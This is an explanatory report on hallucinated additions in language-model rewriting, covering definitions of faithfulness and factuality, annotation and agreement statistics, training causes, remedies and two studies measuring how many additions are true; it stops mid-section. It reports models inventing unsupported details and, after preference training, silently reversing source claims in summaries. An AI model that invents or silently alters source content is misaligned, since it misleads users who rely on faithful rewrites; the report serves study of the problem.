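# Hallucination or Helpful Elaboration? How Added Content in Language Model Rewriting Is Defined, Labelled and Judged

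## What does it mean for a rewrite to add something the source does not say?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. People often use these programs for rewriting, which means supplying a text and asking for another made from it, such as a summary, a simpler version, a paraphrase, a translation or a corrected draft. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to the United Nations University's account of the results, about two-thirds of the writing tasks involved editing, critiquing or translating text the user had supplied.

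The *source* is the text that the user supplies. The output often contains *additions*, a neutral term for content that the source neither states nor implies. For example, a summary may give the year of an election that the news report left undated, or a simplified medical letter may define a word that the doctor did not explain. An addition can be one word or a whole paragraph. Researchers who mark additions call the stretch of output containing each one a *span*.

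Researchers usually call added content *hallucination*, which is not a neutral word. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to computer vision, where it was a positive term for filling in missing detail to sharpen an image. In work on text, it came to mean a fault. But whether an addition is a fault depends on three separate questions: does the source support it, is it true, and does this reader want it for this task?

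### A running example

Here is a short source about an invented patient.

> In March doctors found a blood clot in Mrs Lind's left leg and started her on warfarin. She has a blood test every two weeks, and her dose has not changed since June.

Suppose Mrs Lind's daughter, who has no medical training, asks a model to rewrite this note in plain language. The note is accurate, and Mrs Lind never had any pain in the leg. The table shows the relevant sentence from each of six rewrites.

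| Rewrite | What it contains | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | Does the daughter want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Lind started taking warfarin in March, after doctors found a clot in her left leg. | Paraphrase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three months after doctors found the clot, Mrs Lind was still taking warfarin. | Inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin, a drug that makes it harder for blood to clot. | True definition | No | Yes | Yes |
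| Doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin, which first went on sale as a rat poison. | True but irrelevant fact | No | Yes | No |
| Doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin after she had complained of leg pain for weeks. | Plausible invention | No | No | No |
| Doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin for a clot in her right leg. | Contradiction | No | No | No |

The paraphrase and the inference add nothing to the note. The note doesn't include what happened three months after the diagnosis, but anyone can work it out from the clot in March and the dose in June.

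The definition and the rat-poison fact are both true (warfarin went on sale as a rat poison in the late 1940s), but the source supports neither. They differ only in that the definition helps the daughter understand her mother's treatment, while the rat-poison fact is no use to her and might well frighten her. The answer in the last column also depends on the reader. A pharmacist who asked for a one-line summary would not need the definition, even though the note and the facts about warfarin would be the same.

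### Support and truth

Researchers define "support" using *entailment*, an idea from logic and linguistics. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. People who build and test language software mostly use a looser definition, in which A entails B if a typical reader of A would conclude that B is most likely true.

The looseness matters when, for example, a rewrite states that Mrs Lind got warfarin *because of* the clot. The note only reports the two events one after the other. A logician could imagine some other reason for the drug, but hardly any ordinary reader would. So "because" is an addition by the strict standard and a fair inference by the loose one.

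An output is *faithful* if the source entails everything in it. The output doesn't have to entail the source in return. The paraphrase doesn't entail the note, for example, because it leaves out the blood tests, but it is still faithful because the note entails it. A rewrite can therefore drop most of the source and still be faithful, so omissions are a separate problem from faithfulness.

*Factuality* is whether what an output states is true, whatever the source contains. The definition of warfarin is factual but not faithful. Now suppose that a typist wrote "left" in the source where the hospital's records have "right". The paraphrase that repeats this mistake is then faithful but false, while the rewrite about the right leg is unfaithful but true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar example, in which the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998,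 which is correct but unfaithful to the input.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Someone asks the model where Holmes lives, and it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. They suggest that a researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. They propose that everyone who runs an evaluation declare a *reference world* and a *conflict policy* in advance. The reference world is whatever the claims have to match, such as a source document, a database or the real world. The conflict policy is a rule for which authority takes precedence when two of them disagree. Under this approach, "right leg" is an error if the note about Mrs Lind is the only authority, but a correction if the hospital's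 records override the note.

This clarifies a lot and takes an evaluator two sentences. It doesn't address what the daughter wants, because the framework of Liu and colleagues only labels each claim as true, false or unknown.

The meaning of "factual" also varies between papers. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact to check against, which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. Ji and colleagues separate the two by tying factuality to knowledge of the world, and this report uses the same distinction.

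### Intrinsic, extrinsic and factual hallucination

Three more terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field much of its vocabulary.

- An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents or contradicts information in the source.
- An *extrinsic hallucination* is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts.
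- A *factual hallucination* is content that is absent from the source but true.

In the running example, the right leg is an intrinsic hallucination. The leg pain, the definition and the rat poison are extrinsic, and the last two are also factual hallucinations. Paraphrases and inferences are not hallucinations.

Maynez and colleagues illustrate extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article doesn't give the year of the election, but one model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both include "2016". The year is an extrinsic hallucination, although it is correct. Another model's summary describes Goldsmith's rival, Sadiq Khan, as a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it confirms that he had held the office, so the error is intrinsic.

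An intrinsic hallucination can be true too. An article might mention Barack Obama and, elsewhere, the office of the President, without connecting them. A journalist who knows the connection writes "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because it combines material from the source in a way the source doesn't support. Ji and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an intrinsic hallucination must contradict the source. In their example, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, and the summary gives 2021. "President Obama" contradicts nothing in the article, so by their wording it would be extrinsic.

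The meanings of these terms have since changed further. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for output with no grounding in the model's *training data*, regardless of the source document. By that usage, the definition of warfarin would probably not be extrinsic, since any large body of text explains what warfarin does. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) presents both the older pair of terms and a newer split into "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of terms determines what a benchmark (a standard test set for comparing models) measures. From here on, "extrinsic" has its older meaning, relative to the source.

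None of these terms settles whether an addition is acceptable. Maynez and colleagues reported that the field had no consensus on whether a summary may contain true additions. They themselves accepted background knowledge if it makes the summary better and the result is factual. Ji and colleagues found most of the literature more cautious, because nobody can verify an extrinsic addition from the source. They also found that tolerance is very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where a system has to be engaging as well as faithful.

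### The two criteria in symbols

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote faithfulness and factuality down as two rules for labelling an output, before testing them against each other. They had question answering in mind, where annotators compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. With a source S in place of the reference answer, the rules for an output *a* are:

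**Faithfulness:** label *a* a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* such that S ⊭ *c*.

Under the factuality criterion, an addition is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the source contradicts or that can be checked and is not true.

The sign ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ¬*c* is the denial of *c*. In words, an output fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the source does not support. It fails on factuality only if the source contradicts one of its claims, or if one of its specific, checkable claims is false.

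A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. The sentence about leg pain contains at least two claims, that doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin and that she had complained of pain for weeks, and the second is enough to make the whole sentence fail. The evaluator decides how to split a text into claims. Liu and colleagues warn against losing hedges when doing so, because "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims, and a rewrite that turns one into the other has changed the claim.

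The paraphrase and the inference pass both the faithfulness rule and the factuality rule, while the leg pain and the right leg fail both. The definition and the rat poison fail on faithfulness but pass on factuality. The choice of rule therefore determines whether true additions as a group are accepted, but neither rule separates the definition from the rat poison, and neither accounts for the reader.

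The factuality rule has two further quirks when applied to rewriting instead of question answering. It assumes that the reference is right, which is more reasonable for an answer key than for a hastily typed note. In the case of the typist's mistake, "right leg" is true but fails because the source contradicts it. The rule also allows vague inventions. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday", which is translated into English as Michael *happily* going there with his friend. Valjakka and colleagues reserve "verifiable" for specific details such as names, dates and numbers. Nobody can look up Michael's mood, so "happily" passes on factuality, though few people would accept it in a translation.

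### How annotators apply the definitions

Most of the evidence on additions comes from *annotators*, people who compare outputs with their sources and label them according to written guidelines. The guidelines define the labels and are meant to settle borderline cases in advance. For example, annotators following Valjakka and colleagues' guidelines would accept "Paris, the capital of France" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" but reject "Paris, founded in 1887". They would also accept "I am not sure", because it is unhelpful but asserts nothing false.

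Researchers also have to choose what unit to label. If annotators label whole outputs, an entire output can get a bad label because of one unsupported phrase. If they mark spans, they can pick out only "after she had complained of leg pain for weeks", but they have to agree on where the unsupported part begins and ends. Maynez and colleagues used spans. They trained their annotators in two pilot rounds and told them to ignore the summary's general quality. Three people then marked the unsupported words in each summary and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. Annotators assessed truth only in a separate round, in which they could consult Wikipedia and Google.

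Using several annotators makes it possible to measure how consistently they apply the guidelines. The simplest figure is the percentage of items to which they give the same label, but two people who labelled at random would also agree quite often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 additions, each calls half of them errors, and they agree on 80. Observed agreement is 0.8. If each labelled at random at those rates, both would say "error" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would say "fine" with probability 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

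Two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), which gave a kappa of 0.81. This high agreement shows that they understood the guidelines in much the same way, but it cannot show that the guidelines use the right criterion. Two annotators who follow a strict source-only rule should easily agree that the added definition of warfarin is an error.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger groups if every item gets the same number of labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* also works with missing labels and with ordered scales such as "minor, moderate, severe".

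All three correct for chance agreement, and Cohen's kappa in particular can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Suppose each annotator flags only 10 of the 100 additions, and 5 of these are the same. They now agree on 90 items instead of 80, but kappa falls to 0.44 because two people who almost always say "fine" will agree most of the time by chance. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) call this the kappa paradox in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, and warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

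## Why do language models add content when asked to rewrite?

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word that could come next, given the instruction, the source and the output so far, and the software picks one of the more likely words. No step checks the chosen word against the source. If a rewrite of the note about Mrs Lind has got as far as "Doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin, a", the most likely continuation is a definition, because that is what usually follows such words in texts for lay readers. The model adds content whenever words the source doesn't support are probable enough for the software to pick them, and several stages of training can make them that probable.

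### Training pairs that already contain additions

To teach a model to summarise, developers collect pairs of texts: a source and a *target*, usually a summary that a person wrote. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that every word of the target becomes more probable given the source, even words that the source does not support.

Suppose a patient tells her doctor about weeks of leg pain, and the doctor mentions it in her discharge letter but not in the hospital note. The letter is correct, but a model trained on the note and the letter as a pair has no access to the conversation, so it can only learn from the words "leg pain" to guess at symptoms. It may then add leg pain to the letters of patients who never had any.

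Ji and colleagues call this mismatch *source-reference divergence* and consider it the main way data causes hallucination. It often arises when researchers build very large datasets by pairing existing texts using rules of thumb. It also arises when professional writers add information, as the BBC journalist did by supplying the election year in the summary about Zac Goldsmith.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this cause on records from a Boston hospital in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. They paired doctors' accounts of hospital stays with the discharge instructions doctors wrote for the same patients. In 100 pairs, two medical students found 286 facts in the instructions that the accounts either didn't support or contradicted. The students allowed general medical knowledge, so they wouldn't have counted a definition of warfarin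 as unsupported.

The researchers then removed or replaced these facts by hand. They trained one copy of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on the 100 original pairs and another on the 100 cleaned pairs. On 20 new cases, the first copy produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary and the second 1.55. GPT-4 produced 0.70 when its prompt included five original pairs as examples, 0.40 with five cleaned pairs and 0.45 with no examples. The test was small, and the two annotators, working independently, agreed on only 59% of the hallucinations in the generated summaries. Still, the large drop for Llama is consistent with the idea that training pairs teach a model to add content.

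Models can also add more than their training pairs do. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied conversations in which one person had a short passage to draw on. Two linguists judged 62% of the human replies in one dataset wholly or partly unsupported by the passage. After the early language model GPT-2 was trained on that dataset, 81% of its replies were unsupported. Dziri and colleagues suggested several explanations without testing them, including that one unsupported word makes the next more likely. Chat is only loosely comparable to rewriting, since the researchers counted personal opinions as hallucinations.

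### Knowledge in the weights

Before training a model for particular tasks, developers *pretrain* it on a very large body of general text, and its weights come to store many facts. When the model rewrites a text, both these facts and the source affect the probability of the next word. *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, an analysis by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection tools, includes a simple example. The source named only a television show, *Weekly Idol*, and its two hosts. The model's summary called it a "South Korean" show, which is correct but can only have come from the weights.

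Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured the competition between source and stored knowledge directly. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. In one version, the claim agreed with what models have learned, and in the other it conflicted. They had models summarise both, and calculated:

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees − share when it conflicts

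The gap would be zero if only the source affected the summaries, but with an ordinary prompt it was positive for every model, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. At least 86.6% of summaries were faithful on political, historical and other subjects where models lack firm stored knowledge, so the problem seems to depend on such knowledge.

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from hallucination because models mostly suppressed or changed source content. But some models added content, either by inserting words such as "debunked" or by following the summary with a correction.

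Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried removing the stored knowledge. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders before pretraining, so that the model could not connect facts with names. They compared each model with one trained on the same text with the names left in. On one standard test of answering questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages, the model trained with placeholders scored 44.9%, compared with 35.7% for the model trained with names. It also declined to answer more often (19% against 11%).

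This supports the idea that stored knowledge interferes with a model's use of the source, although these were small models answering questions, not rewriting. A model of this kind could hardly have added "South Korean", because its input would contain a placeholder instead of the show's name. For the same reason, it couldn't add the show's country of origin to help a foreign reader.

### Training on instructions and preferences

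After pretraining, developers usually train a model in at least two more stages. In *instruction tuning*, the model trains on requests paired with good replies. In *preference training*, people, or another model in their place, compare replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. People may prefer fuller, more explanatory replies, which could lead models to explain things even when someone only wants a rewrite. The experiments test this indirectly at best.

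In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, to summarise and to answer questions from supplied passages, then trained it further on general instructions. After this instruction tuning, an automatic faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the prompts forbade new information. Outputs also got longer, which gives more room for additions, but the score fell substantially even among outputs no longer than the human-written answer.

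The instruction data is a likely reason that language models add content when asked to rewrite. Wu and colleagues removed the examples that came with a source text, so in the second round the model practised only replies it had to produce from its own weights. This evidence doesn't involve anyone's preferences.

Zahraei and colleagues tested preference training using models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. The FaithGap of Tulu-3 70B was 4.2 points after instruction tuning and 31.2 after preference training. The gap of the smaller OLMo-3 7B rose from 5.0 to 11.3. In a separate run without any safety examples, instruction tuning added 8.7 points to the gap and preference training added another 11.5.

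So preference training can make summaries less faithful, but much of the change was not elaboration. On safety-related documents, the share of Tulu's summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues propose that faithful summaries of objectionable sources are marked as the worse answer in preference data. Even if they are right, that explanation does not involve a preference for fuller answers.

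*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that models became less accurate on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness after such training, and that instruction tuning caused most of the drop. A multiple-choice test can't measure what a model would add to a text. None of these experiments tested the suspicion properly, which would require changing only how much the raters like explanation and then counting additions in rewrites.

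### Chat habits and open-ended prompts

Much of the data for instruction tuning comes from conversations, where replies contain more than the requested text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a simpler version of a letter may also get an opening line announcing the simpler version, a note on what has changed and an offer to shorten it. These additions contain no false claims about Mrs Lind, but her daughter would have to delete them before forwarding the text. Even the short summary of *Weekly Idol* began with the heading "Summary:".

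In the conversations that Dziri and colleagues studied, around half or more of the unsupported human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, and GPT-2 produced even more of these. Comments can be useful, though. Gemma-3 27B attached a separate disclaimer to 24.4% of its summaries of safety-related documents with doubtful claims. Zahraei and colleagues counted these disclaimers as acceptable because readers can tell them apart from the summary.

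The prompt may also leave unclear whether the user wants added content. "Rewrite this in plain language" doesn't specify whether the daughter wants a definition of warfarin, so whether the model adds one depends on what its training made probable. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* briefly notes that models can misinterpret unclear prompts or alter information to fit what the user seems to intend.

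Vectara's public ranking of models and the result from Wu and colleagues together suggest that vague prompts explain only part of the problem. If they were the main cause, a clear ban should stop most additions. For a later version of its ranking, Vectara instructed models to use only the passage, make no inferences, use no internal knowledge and write no preamble. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, all leading models of late 2025, still hallucinated in more than a tenth of their summaries, though that figure includes contradictions as well as additions.

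### Do reasoning models add more?

A *reasoning model* writes out lengthy reasoning before its answer. Developers train it largely on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported that R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that is not a reasoning model.

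Those rates come from Vectara's own detector. The articles were mostly short, with a median length of about 217 words according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which has several Vectara employees among its authors. When Vectara used general-purpose language models as judges instead, R1's rate was between 3.1% and 4.4%, and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1 did worse by every method, but the gap shrank from over ten percentage points to little more than one.

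In its follow-up, Vectara tested whether reasoning caused R1's additions. It pasted R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and asked V3 to use it when summarising, and V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. Apparently neither R1's reasoning nor reasoning in general was enough to cause the additions.

Vectara then gave five annotators 50 pairs of summaries, with R1 and V3 each summarizing the same article. The annotators found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They called 33 of R1's 46 and 7 of V3's 19 "benign", meaning that world knowledge or common sense supported the added content and a reader would accept or welcome it. Besides "South Korean", R1 had added that the film *Rio* is animated and that the plants in a police raid were cannabis. Vectara called such additions "overhelping".

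Vectara limited the 50 pairs to cases in which its detector had flagged one summary and passed the other, and it concedes that this may have inflated the benign share. Excluding the benign cases leaves 13 bad summaries for R1 and 12 for V3, so nearly all of the difference between the models in this sample came from additions that readers would tolerate. This fits the idea of overhelping, though Vectara doesn't point it out. Vectara suggests that R1's training is responsible for these additions, but this is only a guess.

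Tests of later models have not settled whether reasoning makes models add content. The models that did badly with Vectara's strict prompt can all reason, but the articles were longer and harder than those in the R1 test, and Vectara did not separate benign additions from the rest.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found a more favourable result for reasoning models. They compared three OpenAI reasoning models with the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 on eight kinds of material. On automatic measures, GPT-5's summaries were the most faithful. In a smaller comparison of five systems, human raters also ranked GPT-5 first for faithfulness, but last for conciseness. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and differs from it in many ways besides reasoning, so its higher faithfulness may not be due to reasoning.

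A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only how much it reasons. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort, its faithfulness scores fell on all three datasets they tried. Results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. On scientific papers, the largest amount of reasoning scored worst on one automatic measure and best on another.

The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on the task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about things it could read directly from the supplied material (1.7% instead of 3.7%) but more when it had to work out what would happen next (25.2% instead of 20.1%). The researchers suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps. If so, reasoning should do less harm in a close paraphrase than in a rewrite that fills in causes and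 consequences, but they did not test rewriting.

Reasoning clearly hurt some models when documents contradicted their stored knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues found that asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason first widened its FaithGap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Vectara saw the opposite with V3 on ordinary articles.

How a reasoning model is trained may affect hallucination more than the reasoning itself. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, on factual questions, models hallucinated more when they had been given only part of the usual training, for instance reinforcement learning (training by reward) without a preliminary round of worked examples. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites this finding alongside another study, in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after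 such a round.

Some unsupported material may also never reach the reader. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models answering questions from a passage were less faithful in their reasoning steps than in their answers.

### What reduces additions, and what gets lost

The easiest remedy is a stricter prompt, but it rules out good additions as well as bad ones. Vectara's ban on internal knowledge would stop a model from defining warfarin. Its ban on inference would even stop the model from saying that Mrs Lind was still taking the drug three months after the diagnosis, which the note entails.

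More elaborate prompting does not reliably make summaries more faithful. Yuan and Zhang had GPT-4.1 extract the most important sentences and then use them to write a summary. Human raters found the results very concise (4.42 out of 5) but incomplete (2.77), and less faithful than GPT-5's summaries. Having the model revise its own draft, or choose the best of several, brought the summaries closer to human-written ones but did not make them more faithful. A plain request for a summary did better than most of these methods on one of the two faithfulness measures.

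Some training methods reduce additions by encouraging the model to copy. Dziri and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 trained with *control tokens*, markers that steer it towards objective, source-supported replies. On one dataset, unsupported replies fell from 81% with ordinary GPT-2 to 36%. But 42% of the replies were now "uncooperative", mostly because the model had copied large parts of the source passage without fitting them to the conversation. A rewriting tool that behaved like this would leave much of the doctor's note unchanged for the daughter.

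When Wu and colleagues trained the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that require sticking to a source, it became more faithful, but its score for following general instructions fell by 37.9%. They then tried a compromise called RESET, in which a model trained on both source-based and general instruction tasks produces several replies to each request. Automatic judges score the replies for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance, and the model trains again on the best ones. Faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% compared with mixing the two kinds of training data, without a large drop in the instruction score. This is the best trade-off among these experiments, although the judges that chose the training examples used the same measures as the final evaluation.

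Cleaning the training data, as Hegselmann and colleagues did, seems to have almost no drawbacks by comparison. The two versions of Llama wrote summaries of about the same length and missed about the same number of key facts. Medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary, but with 20 cases, the increase could be due to chance.

Hegselmann and colleagues regarded many of the missing additions as reasonable advice, such as telling a patient to continue antibiotics at home. In one example, they also treated as reasonable an instruction to increase a diabetes drug to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose the record did not support. That seems too generous, since a patient could act on the instruction. The two medical annotators rated the summaries, and Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that patients' own views would have been preferable.

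## How many of the additions are true?

A ban on additions removes little true information if nearly all additions are false, but a lot if many are true. Two early studies measured how often additions to summaries of BBC articles were true. In the first, among the best model's summaries that contained unsupported content, about a tenth were true. In the second, about half of the names, dates and numbers that a model had added were true.

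### The 2020 study: about one in ten

Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a dataset that pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the sentence the journalist wrote to introduce the article. Journalists don't need to repeat a name or date from the introduction further down, so the human summaries contain an unusual number of facts that the rest of the article lacks.

The researchers picked 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models. Three of the models (PtGen, TConvS2S and TranS2S) were trained only on XSum. The fourth, BertS2S, started from BERT, a model that Google pretrained on general text. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the 2,500 summaries. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

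The table gives percentages of all the summaries from each writer. A summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

| Writer | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Either kind | Either kind, yet true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
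| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |

By this count, the journalists hallucinated more often than the best model. But they rarely misrepresented what was in the article, and the models did so at least twice as often.

The last column comes from a second round of annotation, which covered 1,869 of the models' summaries. The "either kind" column implies that only about 1,530 of the models' summaries were hallucinated, so the second round apparently included some that only one or two annotators had marked. Three annotators judged whether each summary was true. They were to call it false if it contradicted the article, and true only if they found evidence for everything in it. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the 2016 London mayoral election. The year is correct, but a search finds no such MP, so the whole summary is false. Maynez and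 colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them.

Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of BertS2S's hallucinations were erroneous. This is slightly too high. Of all the model's summaries, 73.1% contained hallucinations, and 7.8% contained hallucinations that were true. The true share of summaries with hallucinations was therefore about 11%, which leaves 89% false. For the three models without pretraining, the true share was between 3% and 7%. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reused this dataset but dropped the items with inconsistent annotations. Of the remaining items, 92% were non-factual hallucinations.

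### The 2021 study: about half

A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) argued that many additions are true and useful. In its main example, BART, a pretrained model from Facebook, summarizes an article about asylum seekers. The article says that "Mr Juncker" spoke to the European Parliament. The summary begins "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" and says that he set out his proposals in a speech to MEPs.

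The speech to MEPs follows from the article, since MEPs are the members of that parliament. Juncker's office and first name don't follow from it, so they are additions, and both were correct when the article came out. A reader who has never heard of Juncker also learns from his office why his proposals matter.

To find out how common such cases were, Cao and colleagues extracted every *entity* (a name, place, date, number or similar item) from 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. Two of the authors and three graduate students labelled the 2,838 entities. They first checked whether the article supported each entity and, if it didn't, looked for evidence online.

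| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% | Edinburgh Zoo, which the article names |
| Factual hallucination | 441 | 15.5% | Cardiff, as the location of a park that the article names without giving the city |
| Non-factual hallucination | 421 | 14.8% | Waverley, as the name of the café in the Sydney siege |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% | Swansea, as the site of a collapsed power station, when it was a victim's home town |

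Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.809 on 800 of the entities. The researchers reported that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual, but they excluded intrinsic hallucinations. Of the 862 extrinsic hallucinations, 441 (51%) were factual. With the intrinsic cases included, the share is 48%.

### Using probability to separate true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues also built a detector, based on the observation that BART had often given its false additions a low probability. The detector blanks out one entity and computes how probable it is, first without the source and then with it:

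prior probability = P(*e* | *c*)

posterior probability = P(*e* | *c*, S)

Here *e* is the entity, *c* is the rest of the summary and S is the source. One model computes the prior from *c* alone. A second model, trained to fill in missing entities in summaries using the source as well, computes the posterior. If an entity consists of several word pieces, the detector multiplies their probabilities.

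The idea is that the source should provide no extra evidence for a mistake. Nothing in the article about the Sydney siege points to "Waverley", so reading it should hardly make the name more probable. An article about Mr Juncker, asylum quotas and the European Parliament makes "European Commission" more probable, even though it never mentions the Commission. The average posterior probability was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

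The detector classifies a new entity based on the labels of the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and on whether the new entity appears in the source. It separated factual from non-factual entities with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% when every entity missing from the source was treated as false.

But those figures include the many entities that the source supports, which are easier to classify. When the detector had to sort entities into supported, true addition and false addition, only 61% of those it labelled as true additions were correct, and it found only 56% of the false ones. Most of the useful information came from the posterior, the probability given the source, and comparing it with the prior added little. Removing the prior lowered the factuality score (F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms) from 81.8 to 80.1, whereas removing the posterior lowered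 it to 70.3.

To test where the second model's knowledge of the facts came from, Cao and colleagues trained another version of it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Many true additions got a very low probability from this version but a high one from the version trained on BBC articles. So the detector's probabilities partly measure how familiar a detail is from its training articles. Presumably it would wrongly flag a true but obscure detail, and accept a false one that often occurs in similar stories. The invented leg pain in the rewrite about Mrs Lind would be hard for it to detect, because many patients with a clot in the leg do have pain.

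### Why the two counts differ

The two studies used different models, and the better one may have learned more facts in training. In the 2020 study, the pretrained model had the highest share of true additions, and BART was a stronger pretrained model. Neither study ran both models under the same rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The choice of unit probably matters more. In the 2020 study, a single false detail made the whole summary false, as "Goldwin" did. If half of all added details were true, independently of each other, half of the summaries with one added detail would be true, but only a quarter of those with two and an eighth of those with three. On average, each annotator marked about one extrinsic span per BertS2S summary. Marked spans in those summaries averaged about six words, enough for several details.

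The 2020 labels can't be used to count the true details. When Cao and colleagues tried to reuse them, they had to assume that every added entity inside an extrinsic span of a false summary was false, which would make even the correct "2016" an error. But their own count of entities leaves out much of what a model can invent. "After she had complained of leg pain for weeks" contains no name, and the false part is mostly the event.

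Maynez and colleagues also counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was, while Cao and colleagues report no such requirement. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because Fleiss' kappa for Maynez and colleagues' truth judgements was between 0.88 and 0.91, so split votes must have been rare. Their annotators agreed less about which words were unsupported (0.67 to 0.73).

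Both studies counted unverifiable claims as untrue. This lowers both figures, but probably the 2020 figure more, because a whole sentence is more likely than a name to contain something that nobody can check. Counting such claims as errors quadruples the error rate in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), which manually reviewed 983 news articles generated by a language model. It found factual contradictions in 0.75% of the articles and suspected inventions that it could neither confirm nor refute in another 2.25%.

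The 2020 figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a whole summary. The 2021 figure is a better estimate of how often an individual addition is true, but it covers only entities added by one model on one unusual dataset.

### Should a summary contain true additions?

The two studies started a dispute about what a summary may contain. One side takes the document alone as what Liu, Gangal and colleagues call the reference world, and the other adds what is known about the document's subject.

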